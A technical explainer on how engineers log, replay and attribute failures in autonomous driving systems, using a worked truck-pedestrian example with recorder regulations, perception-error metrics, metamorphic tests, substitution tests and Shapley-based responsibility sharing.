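Cameras, lidars and computers each have a clock, and engineers can only combine their records if the clocks agree. At 15 m/s, an offset of 100 ms misplaces an object by 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 m. Suppose a camera whose clock is 100 ms slow photographs a pedestrian 40 m ahead. It timestamps the image with the moment when she was 41.5 m ahead. An engineer who compares the detection with an accurate record of her position will find a 1.5 m error and may blame the detector, even though it measured the distance correctly.

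Clock errors can also reverse the order of events. If the planner chose an action 50 ms after a detection but its clock is 100 ms slow, the recording shows the choice first. The planner then appears to have acted without the detection.

Setting the clocks once a day is not enough. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million gains or loses 72 ms every hour. Networked devices therefore compare clocks continually, often with the Precision Time Protocol. A reference computer sends a message at time t₁, and the camera receives it at t₂ by its own clock. The camera replies at t₃, and the reference computer receives the reply at t₄. The camera's offset is

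[(t₂ − t₁) − (t₄ − t₃)] / 2.

If the four times are 0, 101, 111 and 12 ms, the offset is (101 + 99) / 2 = 100 ms, so the camera's clock is 100 ms fast. The formula is exact only if messages take equally long in both directions. If one direction takes 2 ms longer, the estimate is wrong by 1 ms, or 15 mm of travel. A recorder should store the estimated offsets with the data, so that engineers can correct the times afterwards.

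### Buffers, triggers and lost beginnings

The volume of data determines how much of a trip's recording a truck can keep. Bédard and colleagues tested overhead with message sizes and rates based on typical robots, from 1 KiB (1,024 bytes) sent 100 times a second to 256 KiB sent 2,000 times a second. The table compares those extremes with two simple calculations for the truck.

| Data | Rate | One hour | 14 seconds |
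|---|---|---|---|
| 100 obstacles at 100 bytes each, 10 times a second | 0.1 MB/s | 0.36 GB | 1.4 MB |
| Smallest and slowest messages in the test | 0.1 MB/s | 0.37 GB | 1.4 MB |
| One uncompressed camera, 1920 × 1080 pixels, 30 images a second | 187 MB/s | 672 GB | 2.6 GB |
| Largest and fastest messages in the test | 524 MB/s | 1.9 TB | 7.3 GB |

An obstacle list takes up less than a thousandth of the space of one raw camera stream. The truck can record obstacles, forecasts and scored actions continuously for weeks, while raw images from several cameras would fill a large disk within hours. Compressing the images saves space but may remove detail that the detector used.

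Engineers use a rolling buffer for the bulky data, which holds the last few seconds by overwriting the oldest data as new data arrives. The UN rules for crash recorders in ordinary cars (available on EUR-Lex) define "capture" as this kind of temporary, continually updated storage. When a trigger such as a collision occurs, the recorder copies the buffer to permanent memory and usually keeps recording for a few more seconds.

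SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from an engineering society, treats recording the five seconds before an event as enough. That would cover the truck's collision, which takes 3.8 s in all. The truck travels from 50 m to 25 m in 1.7 s, takes 0.5 s to react and brakes for about 1.6 s before it hits the pedestrian.

Other faults start earlier. In the deer simulation described in the previous section, the monitor first raised an alarm 7.2 s before the collision, so even a seven-second buffer would have begun just after it. A position estimate can drift for minutes before the truck leaves its lane. In such cases the buffer contains only propagated errors, and engineers may mistake the earliest one recorded for the original error.

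A continuous log of the smaller data may show when the position estimate began to drift, even though the images from that moment are gone. The truck can also save its whole world model every minute or so, which gives engineers a known state to work forward from.

The choice of trigger determines which faults leave a detailed record. With a collision trigger, the truck that detects pedestrians only at 25 m would save nothing at 10 m/s, because it stops in time. A trigger based on the predicted time to collision catches near misses, but it does not fire if the truck never detects the pedestrian, because the truck then calculates no time to collision. Engineers can cover that case with triggers that do not depend on the detector, such as hard braking, an impact or a disagreement between two sensors.

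### What a repeatable replay needs

To repeat a run from its recording, engineers also need the exact software, trained models, configuration and sensor calibration, the contents of the world model when the recording began, and the starting value of any random-number generator. During the replay, the software has to take the time from the recording, because a module that reads the computer's current time may discard every message as hours out of date.

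The order of messages also affects the replay. If a module uses the latest message from each topic, and an obstacle list arrives 5 ms later in the replay than it did on the truck, the module may combine a new position estimate with an old obstacle list. Engineers can prevent this by recording which messages the module used each time it ran and supplying the same set in the replay.

A neural network can produce different outputs from identical inputs, because a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order from run to run. If a computer rounds to three significant digits at every step, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but they can still move a detection's confidence score across a threshold.

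Engineers can replay an unchanged recording ten times and compare every module's output with the original run. If the replays differ from each other, a difference that appears after a repair may be due to chance rather than the repair.

### What the law requires recorders to keep

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping, in which the vehicle drives itself within a lane. It requires a recorder that logs when the system starts, stops or prompts the driver to take over, along with any emergency manoeuvre, severe failure or detected collision. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to one second, and a link to the software version. The regulation does not require the recorder to keep perceived objects, forecasts or rejected actions.

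If the truck in the example had carried only this recorder, the entries would have been the same (system active, emergency braking, collision) whether the cause was late detection, a wrong forecast or a high threshold. The recorded times would not have distinguished these causes either, because the truck covers 15 m in a second.

A UN framework document quoted by Doherty (2021) says recorder data should serve "to establish the cause of any crash". By 2022 the responsible UN working party had settled on the narrower aims of monitoring overall safety and identifying when the automated system was in control, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Similarly, IGARR's guidance, *United Nations new regulation for emergency lane keeping system* (2025), describes records of control transitions that help clarify whether the driver or the system was driving.

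UN Regulation No. 185 will cover automated driving systems in general and requires a recorder. It can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest, and only if no more than a fifth of the parties object. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and gives the parties six months to object. UN News (2026) had reported in June that the regulation would enter into force in about a month.

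The new recorder will hold more evidence about perception. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April correction to the draft that makes visual images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. Images can show that a pedestrian was visible, but not whether the software detected them. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) also lists a February proposal on "detected objects" from the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. The published summaries of these amendments do not mention forecasts or rejected actions.

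China's recorder standard, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026, as SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity, Software Updates, and Automated Driving Data* notes. The consultation draft, *Intelligent and connected vehicle*, sets separate recording requirements for two types of system, along with rules for storing and reading the data, preventing tampering and ensuring the data survives a crash. A safety standard for the driving systems themselves, GB 44721-2026, follows in July 2027.

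Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use, but the article does not specifically require them to record perceived objects, forecasts or rejected actions. The article does not apply directly to the truck, because the Act leaves vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, but it would apply to a software agent that screens job applicants, for example. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest.

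Access to the records varies as much as their content. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* describes an emerging UN expectation that authorised parties can retrieve recorder data in a secure, standard format. Under the AI Act, providers must give authorities access to logs on a reasoned request. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance in September 2026 that lets courts order manufacturers, sellers and operators to hand over complete event records when needed to establish the cause of a crash. Such an order does little to help attribute fault if the vehicle never saved its forecasts.

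The UN rules may still change. The same guide reports that China, the EU, Japan, the UK, the US and others asked in November 2026 for authority to prepare amendments to Regulation No. 185, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final ones a year later. Until a law requires trucks to keep their forecasts and rejected actions, whether they do depends on the manufacturer and on what the buyer put in the contract.

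## Checking each function against what it should have produced

A recording shows what each function produced, but engineers also need to know what it should have produced. They can work along the path from sensor to brakes with six questions:

1. Was the sensor output sound?
2. Did the world model match ground truth, an independent record of what was actually the case?
3. Did the world model hold the kind of information the task needs?
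4. Did the conclusions follow from the world model?
5. Was the choice right, given those conclusions?
6. Did the vehicle carry out the command?

The middle four follow distinctions that Sparrow and colleagues draw. Questions 4 and 5 compare a function with its own input, so a propagated error does not count against a function that merely passed it on. In the truck example, each of the three faults then gives a single "no" when the pedestrian is 50 m away:

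| Question | Late detection | Wrong forecast | Threshold too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sensor output | Yes, she is visible in the images | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Match with ground truth | **No, the lane is empty** | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Kind of information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Conclusions | Yes, an empty lane should stay clear | **No, she is unlikely to leave in time** | Yes, collision probability 0.6 |
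| 5. Choice | Yes, nothing to brake for | Yes, nothing to brake for | **No, 0.6 is ample reason to brake** |
| 6. Command | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Engineers should answer all six questions even after the first "no", because a truck with two faults may give two.

### Where ground truth comes from

Ground truth has to come from something other than the system under test. On a surveyed test range, engineers know the position of every marker to within centimetres, and they can fit a pedestrian dummy with a satellite receiver that records its movements. This tests real sensors, but only in staged encounters.

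A simulator stores the exact position and speed of everything in it. Wang and colleagues take their ground truth from the CARLA driving simulator, so a program can check every frame without human help. But simulated sensor data can differ from real data, so a detector that finds simulated pedestrians at 50 m may not find real ones at that distance.

After a failure on an ordinary road, engineers usually have to label the recording by hand. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, used road-test recordings in which trained annotators had marked each object's location, heading, category and outline in lidar scans. Annotators can use later frames that the truck did not yet have. Once a pedestrian is obvious at 20 m, they can trace her back through earlier frames to 50 m, but they cannot label someone whom no sensor recorded.

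Comparing detections with labels also has limits. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, tested three perception systems partly on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings with two labelled frames a second. A truck travelling at 15 m/s covers 7.5 m between those frames. The researchers matched a detection to a labelled object if their centres were within 2 m of each other. A car detected 1.9 m from its labelled position therefore counts as found, while one detected 2.1 m away counts as two errors, a missed car and a phantom one, although a planner might treat both positions alike.

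### Incorrect and incomplete world models

Even with perfect labels, the comparison takes work, because a machine rarely stores its surroundings in the terms a person would use. An annotator writes "pedestrian, 50 m ahead", while the truck's world model may hold a grid of half-metre squares, each with a probability of being occupied. Engineers have to decide which squares the pedestrian would cover and what probability counts as a detection.

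Sparrow and colleagues add that whether a world model is "correct" depends on the mission. An entry that no function reads has no value, and the information people find most useful for a task may not be what the machine needs most. A correct entry may also arrive too late to use. One practical approach is to compare answers to questions that the task raises, such as whether anything is in the lane within stopping distance.

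A world model can pass this comparison and still be inadequate. An incorrect world model conflicts with ground truth, while an incomplete one, like that of the vehicle on ice described earlier, lacks information needed for good decisions. Suppose the truck is travelling at 15 m/s and ice reduces its braking deceleration from 5 to 1.5 m/s², which increases its stopping distance from 30 m to 82.5 m. If a pedestrian is standing 90 m ahead, the truck can stop in time only if it brakes almost at once. But its world model contains no information about the ice, so the planner doesn't brake until she is about 30 m away, and the truck hits her.

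To find this fault, engineers can look for two situations that need different actions but produce the same world model, such as the same pedestrian on a dry road and on an icy one. Comparing the model's entries with ground truth will not reveal the fault. The model may lack a kind of information entirely, or the information it holds may be too coarse. Sparrow and colleagues give the example that knowing it rained in the past week is less useful than knowing it has been raining for half an hour. They advise looking for missing kinds of information early in development, because the remedy may be another sensor.

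### Judging forecasts and choices by their own inputs

To check a forecast fairly, engineers have to allow for errors in the forecaster's input. Wang and colleagues do this by adding the detector's position error to the correct path. If the detector places a pedestrian 2 m too far to the right, they shift the path she actually followed 2 m to the right and compare the forecast with the shifted path. If the two agree, the forecaster worked correctly. The method assumes that the position error stays the same throughout the forecast, which the researchers consider reasonable for about half a second to a second.

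Similarly, they count a planner error whenever a planned position overlaps the predicted position of an object the planner knew about. For control, they compare the vehicle's actual position and speed with the planned ones. If the truck's plan calls for braking at 5 m/s² from 15 m/s, its speed should be 10 m/s after one second.

These checks miss some failures. A planner that stops for no reason passes the check because it never overlaps anything. The perception check averages over the objects the module detected, so a pedestrian it missed completely adds nothing to the error, at least in the published formula.

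Engineers also cannot tell from a single outcome whether a probability was right. If the truck estimates a 0.6 chance of a collision and the pedestrian then steps aside, the forecast may still have been sound. Engineers need many encounters with similar forecasts. If the truck estimated a collision probability of about 0.02 in each of 200 encounters, simulating them all with the truck keeping its speed should produce about four collisions. Sixty collisions would show that the forecasts are far too low.

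Sparrow and colleagues define a bad choice as one that conflicts with the mission's goals and priorities even though the system's understanding of the world is complete and correct. Engineers can apply this definition by rescoring the candidate actions, using the recorded forecast and harms that the team has agreed on. Suppose they assign a harm of 100 to a collision and 1 to an unneeded stop. With a collision probability of 0.6, the expected harm is 60 for keeping speed and 0.4 for braking, so the truck should have braked.

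Results in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving* (2026) suggest that comparing a system's choice with what a human driver did in the same place is an unreliable check. A driving system called UniAD had the smallest average distance from the recorded human path in its group, but the second-worst score when it controlled a simulated car. Across the systems compared, the correlation between the two measures was weak (−0.36) and could easily have been due to chance. A score from the NAVSIM benchmark, which simulates each plan for a few seconds and penalises outcomes such as collisions, had a much stronger correlation with driving quality (0.90 across eight systems).

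### Why the size of an error is a poor guide

Answering Question 2 will usually reveal many errors, most of which had nothing to do with the failure. The truck might misplace a parked car in a side street by 5 m without any effect, while a 1 m error that places a pedestrian on the pavement when she is in the lane could kill her. The same is true of forecasts. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, illustrate two predictions with equal errors, only one of which makes the vehicle change course. In tests described in *EMPERROR* (2024), even minor, plausible detection errors caused a planner trained to imitate human driving to produce unsafe plans.

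Kaul and colleagues rank missed objects by the braking they would demand. For a stationary object at distance R, a vehicle with speed v and reaction time t needs a deceleration of

a = v² / [2(R − vt)].

If the truck detects the pedestrian 50 m away, it can stop gently, braking at 15² / [2 × (50 − 7.5)] = 2.6 m/s². At 30 m it must brake at 5 m/s², its maximum. If it detects the pedestrian only at 25 m, it cannot stop in time, because it would have to brake at 6.4 m/s².

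By this and related measures, between 65% and 93% of the errors that Kaul and colleagues examined fell below their thresholds for a critical error. Many of the rest were wrongly flagged as critical. Because the method ignores lanes, about 90% of the missed cars it scored as critical on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path.

A distant error can be more serious than a near one. Li and Yang considered a car travelling at 14 m/s that needed about 30 m to stop. Missing an obstacle at 30 m mattered most, because detecting it would have been just in time to prevent a collision. The car would have hit an obstacle at 20 m even if it had detected it. Two existing measures nonetheless rated a missed obstacle as more serious the closer it was.

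### Measuring how much an error changes the plan

A more direct approach is to measure what the error does to the plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds or so, given a map and the surrounding objects. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Then they compare the two sets of probabilities using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The planning KL-divergence, or PKL, of a detector A is

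PKL(A) = Σ_Δ D_KL( p(x_{t+Δ} | o\*) ‖ p(x_{t+Δ} | A(s)) ),

where x_{t+Δ} is the car's position a time Δ from now, o\* is the true set of objects, and A(s) is the set that the detector produces from the sensor data s. A perfect detector scores zero.

Suppose at one moment the truck can only be stopped or moving. When the detector finds the pedestrian, the planner gives "stopped" a probability of 0.9. If the detector misses her, the probability falls to 0.1, and the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76. If the detector instead misses a parked car in a side street, and the probability falls only to 0.88, the divergence is about 0.002.

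On nuScenes, PKL became worse when the researchers removed closer or faster vehicles, while the benchmark's standard score stayed roughly the same. The researchers also asked people which of two flawed sets of detections was more dangerous, using pairs on which PKL and the standard score disagreed. People's choices agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. The respondents were online workers without technical training, though, and some of their comments suggest they misunderstood the task.

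Li and Yang object that a change in behaviour is not the same as a cost. A car may make a wide detour around a traffic cone that is not there, which is harmless, while another barely changes its path and hits a real cone. Their alternative, TIP, measures how far an error weakens the planner's preference for the best action. If ξ is the expected benefit of the truly best action a\* minus that of an alternative a, then

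TIP = min over a of [ξ with detected objects − ξ with true objects].

Ten drivers compared the severity of errors in pairs of scenes. When TIP and PKL disagreed, the drivers agreed with TIP 61% of the time.

TIP does not measure harm either, as the truck shows. With the harms used above and a collision probability of 0.6, braking is better than keeping speed by 60 − 0.4 = 59.6. With nobody in the lane, keeping speed is better by 1. Missing a real pedestrian and detecting a phantom one both shift the preference by 60.6, but their consequences are very different:

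| Perception error | PKL at one moment | TIP | Extra expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a real pedestrian | 1.76 | −60.6 | 59.6 |
| Detects a pedestrian who is not there | 1.76 | −60.6 | 1 |
| Misses a parked car in a side street | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the most useful for diagnosis. It compares the action the truck chose to the one it would have chosen with correct perception, and scores both against the true scene.

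Pham Cong and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, also score actions against the true scene, to test whether better detection leads to better decisions. They ran detectors at low and high resolution and passed the results to several planners and controllers. Of the upgrades that changed the decision's score, between 34% and 62% made it worse. In one case, the detector found a bus at high resolution that it had missed at low resolution, but the software then wrongly placed the bus in the car's path, and the car braked hard unnecessarily.

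A repair that improves detection scores may therefore leave the failure in place or cause a new one. These results cover only single decisions, but the researchers also let some simulations continue for eight seconds. In the 70 cases where the upgrade changed the outcome, the single-decision score predicted the direction of the change only 57% of the time, which is consistent with chance.

Engineers can also map in advance where a missed object would matter. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) insert an imaginary object at one position after another and record where it changes the planner's action. For a truck keeping its speed, the map would cover a stretch of lane ahead and little else. Once the truck is braking as hard as it can, the map is empty, because another object cannot make it brake harder. The researchers designed the method to save computation,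 but it would also show an investigator which missing detections to look for first.

They also identify the detections that support the current action. Removing objects one at a time is not enough for this, because if two pedestrians each justify braking, the truck still brakes when either is removed.

The planner used for such a test must be sound. The truck with the 0.9 threshold keeps its speed whether or not it detects the pedestrian at 50 m, so a map made with its own planner would show that miss as harmless.

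### Checks that need no ground truth

Test vehicles record far more data than anyone can label, but engineers can check a function without labels by changing its input in a way that should either leave the output the same or change it predictably. Software testers call this expected relationship a metamorphic relation. For example, if engineers brighten an image slightly, the detector should still find the same pedestrian in the same place, and if they mirror the image, it should find the pedestrian on the opposite side. When the relation fails, at least one of the two outputs is wrong.

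Testers learn less when the relation holds, because a detector that misses the pedestrian in both the original and the brightened image also satisfies it. In *How We Test Self-Driving Cars And How We Explain Their Failures*, Gilpin describes another check that needs no labels, which compares perception outputs with common-sense rules. An "adult pedestrian" 1.64 m tall and about 0.6 m wide would pass, because the size is plausible. This check has a similar gap, since it cannot test an object that perception never reported.

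Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, use metamorphic relations to attribute failures in systems made of several neural networks. They run the system on an original input and an altered one, and record every module's output. Z_i is 1 if module i breaks any of its relations and 0 if it satisfies them all. A run counts as a system failure if any module has Z_i = 1. The failure contribution of module i is

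FC_i = (failed runs in which Z_i = 1) / (all failed runs).

Dividing each FC_i by the sum for all modules gives attribution scores, α_i, that add up to 1.

Suppose engineers run the truck's software on 100 altered recordings, and at least one module is inconsistent in 40 of them:

| Inconsistent modules | Runs | Did the braking change? |
|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 28 | No |
| Forecaster only | 4 | No |
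| Forecaster and planner | 8 | Yes |

The failure contributions are 28/40 = 0.70 for the detector, 12/40 = 0.30 for the forecaster and 8/40 = 0.20 for the planner. The attribution scores are therefore 0.58, 0.25 and 0.17, so a team that relied on them would start with the detector. But the detector was consistent in all eight runs in which the braking changed, and its 28 inconsistencies might be small shifts in the outlines of distant cars.

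This problem arises because the definition of a system failure includes any module's inconsistency, even if the final output stays the same. If the engineers count only the eight runs in which the braking changed, the detector scores 0, and the forecaster and planner score 0.5 each. But the planner may have responded correctly to a changed forecast. The formula does not separate propagated errors from original ones, so the engineers would still need question 5 to decide whether the planner was at fault.

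Chowdhury and D'Souza tested the method on a vision system for a railway maintenance vehicle. A detector finds objects along the track and passes some, such as speed signs and signals, to one of five classifiers. The researchers altered railway images with noise, blur, simulated weather, and changed brightness and contrast. The detector had the highest score for all ten alterations they list, from 0.07 with one type of noise to 0.50 with changed brightness. The speed-sign classifier scored between 0.02 and 0.35, and the main-signal classifier between 0.01 and 0.22. The other three classifiers never ran.

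These results are weak evidence that the detector was the main source of trouble. The scores for each alteration should add up to 1, but the sums range from 0.10 to 1.05, so it is unclear what the scores measure. The detector also had to satisfy four relations, compared with one for each classifier, which gave it more ways to fail. The researchers did not plant a known fault to see whether the scores would identify it.

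The detector's relations could also miss a serious error. They required the objects found in the altered image to be a subset of those found in the original, with the same labels and nearly the same outlines. This suits thick fog, which can hide a sign completely. But a detector that finds nothing in a light mist also passes, even if it misses a visible pedestrian, as the truck with late detection does. For mild alterations, engineers need a stricter rule that requires the detector to still find every nearby object.

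### Why the first abnormal module may not be the source

Chowdhury and D'Souza warn that blaming the first module along the path whose output looks wrong can mislead engineers, because an earlier error may be too subtle to fail any check. Suppose the detector places the pedestrian 0.8 m too far to one side, within a tolerance of 1 m. If that puts her on the pavement, the forecast of a clear lane will be the first output to fail a comparison with what happened.

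A diagnosis system can avoid blaming modules for errors they received by suspending judgement on them. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a system that marks a group of modules "IGNORE" when something the group depends on has failed. In one test, the researchers injected a localisation failure, and the perception group switched to this state immediately. However, a separate fault in perception would stay hidden until localisation worked again.

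*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) manually analysed failures in Apollo and traced them to chains of errors more often than one would expect, given the usual practice of looking for a single source. In one simulation, Apollo detected a pedestrian only at close range. It slowed down in time to avoid hitting the pedestrian, but then followed them instead of waiting for them to pass, and moved towards the wrong destination. Correcting the late detection, which was the first error, would not fix the planner's error of following the pedestrian.

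A later function can also look abnormal because it is compensating for an error in an earlier one. Suppose the truck's detector places pedestrians 5 m farther away than they are, and engineers have set the planner to brake 5 m early to compensate. If the check on the detector allows errors of up to 6 m, the detector passes. The planner is then the first module to fail its check, because it starts braking at a perceived distance of 35 m when 30 m should be enough. If the team changes the planner to brake at a perceived 30 m, the truck will start braking when the pedestrian is only 25 m away.

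In some systems, information also flows from the planner back to perception. In the method that Pham Cong and colleagues propose, the planner's sensitivity determines which parts of the image the detector examines at high resolution. If a fault makes the planner insensitive to a pedestrian at the kerb, the detector may never examine that area closely and may miss her. The world model will then fail question 2, although the fault is in the decision function. To locate the fault, engineers would have to correct one function's output at a time and rerun the failure.

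## Replacing one function's output and running the failure again

In a substitution test, engineers correct one function's output, run the failure again and check whether it still happens. If the truck stops in time once they correct its perception of the pedestrian, the collision depended on a perception error. If it still hits her, either its perception was already correct or something else was also wrong.

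The corrected output should be what the function ought to have produced from the input it had. Suppose detection is late, and engineers give the planner a forecast based on where the pedestrian really went. The planner then brakes for someone the truck has not detected. The collision disappears, and the forecaster appears to be at fault although it only passed on perception's error. With an empty lane in the world model at 50 m, the correct forecast is that the lane will stay clear. Under this rule, the truck's faults give these results:

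| Fault | Nothing corrected | Perception corrected | Forecast corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late detection | Collides | Stops | Collides | Stops |
| Wrong forecast | Collides | Collides | Stops | Stops |
| Threshold too high | Collides | Collides | Collides | Collides |
| Late detection and wrong forecast | Collides | Collides | Collides | Stops |
| Late detection and threshold too high | Collides | Collides | Collides | Collides |

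When the truck has both late detection and a wrong forecast, correcting only one doesn't help, so an engineer who tried the corrections one at a time might conclude that neither function was at fault. Correcting perception also reveals a high threshold that late detection had hidden, because the truck still collides.

Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, reports a case in which one module hid another's fault in a program that chooses investments in a simulated market. Giving the program the true state of the market did not detectably improve its results, even though its own detector often missed crises. The next module reproduced only 29% of the difference in average returns between booms and crises, so it lost most of the benefit a better detector could provide. Alzahrani therefore records such a result as "unresolved", not as evidence that perception works.

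### Fixed recordings and reactive simulators

Engineers who have kept the data needed for a replay can substitute the output on a fixed recording or in a simulator. On a fixed recording, the software receives the same sensor data whatever it does. If the truck now detects the pedestrian at 50 m, the software will command braking, but the sensor data will still come from a truck that did not brake at that point. Two seconds later, a braking truck would have travelled 20 m, but the recorded truck has travelled 30 m. Engineers can therefore use the recording to see whether the planner's first decision changes, but not whether the truck would have stopped in time.

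A simulator generates new sensor data from the truck's new position, but other road users can still make the test invalid. If they repeat their recorded movements, a car following the truck keeps its old speed and hits it from behind when the truck brakes earlier than it did in the recording. In *AETHER*, a simulator built from real driving logs, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that repeating recorded traffic inflates collision rates and undercounts the collisions the tested vehicle causes.

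Simulated drivers that react can introduce errors. *DriveE2E* (2025) warns that they may be unstable or unrealistic, and uses recorded movements so that others can reproduce its tests. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) also tests against recorded traffic, because results with reactive drivers would depend partly on how well the simulator predicts them. These are good reasons to use recorded traffic when comparing driving systems, but in a substitution test the correction is supposed to change how the truck moves, so the road users near it need to react.

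### Dividing responsibility between two functions

A simulated failure may not happen in every replay, because message timing and the pedestrian's movements can vary slightly. Suppose a truck has faults in both perception and forecasting. With nothing corrected, 40 of 100 replays end in a collision. Correcting only perception reduces that number to 10, correcting only the forecasts reduces it to 25, and correcting both reduces it to zero.

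The uncorrected truck avoids the collision in 60 of its 100 replays, so a single safe replay with correct perception would prove little. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark for diagnosing failures of language-model agents, accounts for this with a "placebo". It replays both the agent's original action and the corrected one, then subtracts the original's success rate from the corrected action's.

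How many collisions a correction prevents depends on which one the engineers make first:

| Order | Prevented by correct perception | Prevented by correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, then forecasts | 40 − 10 = 30 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Forecasts, then perception | 25 − 0 = 25 | 40 − 25 = 15 |
| Average | 27.5 | 12.5 |

The average over all possible orders is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. If v(S) is the number of collisions prevented by correcting a set of functions S, and there are n functions in all, the share of function i is

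φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The shares always add up to the total, here 40. The calculation needs a result for every combination of corrections, so five modules at 100 replays each would take 3,200 replays.

The order matters because some collisions happen only when both errors occur together, so correcting either one prevents them. Correcting perception alone prevents 30 of the 40 collisions, and correcting forecasts alone prevents 15. These add up to 45, so if no collision needs both corrections, about five are counted twice. The Shapley value divides those five equally, giving perception 25 + 2.5 = 27.5 and forecasting 10 + 2.5 = 12.5.

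It also divides responsibility equally when either fault alone is enough to cause the failure, as *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) points out. If correcting either function alone prevented no collisions but correcting both prevented all 40, each function would get a share of 20.

Perfectly repairing perception alone would prevent 30 collisions, although its share is 27.5, so engineers should use the four original counts to choose what to repair first. The share is also not the probability that perception is at fault. The shares apply only to this scene and these two functions, and with 100 independent replays per condition, each has a margin of error of about 7.

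Shapley values are more useful for ranking many modules. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) calculated them by replacing modules in language-model agents and found that combinations of high-scoring modules performed better.

### Taking the correct outputs from a simulator

Wan, Huai and colleagues automated substitution tests for Apollo in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024). The simulator has every object's actual position and scripted movement, so it can supply correct outputs for perception, localisation and prediction. To replace control, it moves the car exactly along the planned path.

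Nobody has a perfect planner to substitute, so the tool tests planning by elimination. If the failure persists when every other function's output is correct, the tool attributes it to the planner. That would be wrong if no planner could have prevented the collision, for example because a pedestrian stepped out 10 m in front of a truck that needs 30 m to stop.

If another module is responsible, the tool finds the last moment when correct outputs would still have prevented the failure. It uses binary search, repeatedly halving the stretch of the drive that could contain that moment. For the truck with late detection, the moment would come about 30 m from the pedestrian, even though the detector first failed at 50 m or earlier.

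The tool identified the right module for all eight real Apollo bugs in the test, taking at most 17 minutes for each. Seven of the eight were in planning, however, so always choosing planning would have been right seven times. The tool's perfect score on faults planted in five different modules is better evidence, although each case contained only one fault.

Wan and colleagues justify assuming a single faulty module by arguing that two independent faults will rarely occur together, since Waymo's cars drive up to 18,000 miles between disengagements. But faults need not be independent. A dark, wet road could make both detection and forecasting worse. Many of the simulated collisions described earlier also did not trace to errors in a single module.

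### ROCAS: changing the scene, then the settings

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, avoid the need for correct outputs by changing the scene instead. Their tool works in four steps:

1. It reconstructs the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the car and other objects, using the last 30 seconds.
2. It alters or removes outside objects until the accident no longer happens. It may change a car's speed, a truck's angle or the colour of a traffic light, and it looks for the smallest change that works.
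3. It compares the modules' messages in the two runs. Some differences are only noise, so it looks for the moment when the difference on each channel suddenly jumps. It then works back from control, linking jumps up to three seconds apart, and picks the module that diverged first.
4. It searches that module's settings for the smallest change that prevents the accident without altering how the car drove beforehand.

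In one accident, Apollo hit a car moving at 0.98 m/s because it had treated the car as stationary. When ROCAS raised the car's speed to 1.2 m/s, Apollo no longer hit it. The two runs' messages diverged first in prediction, at 4.5 s, then in planning at 7.0 s and control at 7.1 s, so ROCAS searched the prediction settings. It found that Apollo treated anything slower than 0.99 m/s as stationary, and that lowering this limit to 0.5 m/s prevented the collision.

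In another case, LAV, an open-source research system, stopped abruptly behind a red truck in a roundabout. LAV brakes when a neural network gives a braking probability above 0.1. From that angle the truck looked somewhat like a red light, and the probability rose to about 0.2. LAV drove on when ROCAS removed the truck. Raising the braking threshold also prevented the stop, but changing the speed limit did not.

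A threshold of 0.1 does look too low, but ROCAS raised the same setting to 0.9 for another type of accident, in which LAV stopped for a traffic light meant for a different direction. At 0.9, LAV would drive through a real red light if the network gave it a probability of 0.8. Feng and colleagues tested the changed settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original scenes, and the cars completed more of their missions than before. But those scenes may not have included a red light that the car had to obey.

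The full test covered 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, and ROCAS found a setting that prevented the accident in ten of the types. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and a search of all the modules found nothing in 12 hours. Limiting the search to one module shrinks it by 85.8% on average across the four main modules, and by 80% for planning, the module to which ROCAS attributed most of the accidents.

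ROCAS attributed both types of unresolved accident to perception. In four accidents, other vehicles hit a stationary Apollo car from the side or behind. In three more, LAV had no possible route to its destination and wandered into a kerb or vegetation. Feng and colleagues say these accidents happened because the systems lacked features, such as the ability to back out of a blocked corner. If they are right, the perception label was also wrong.

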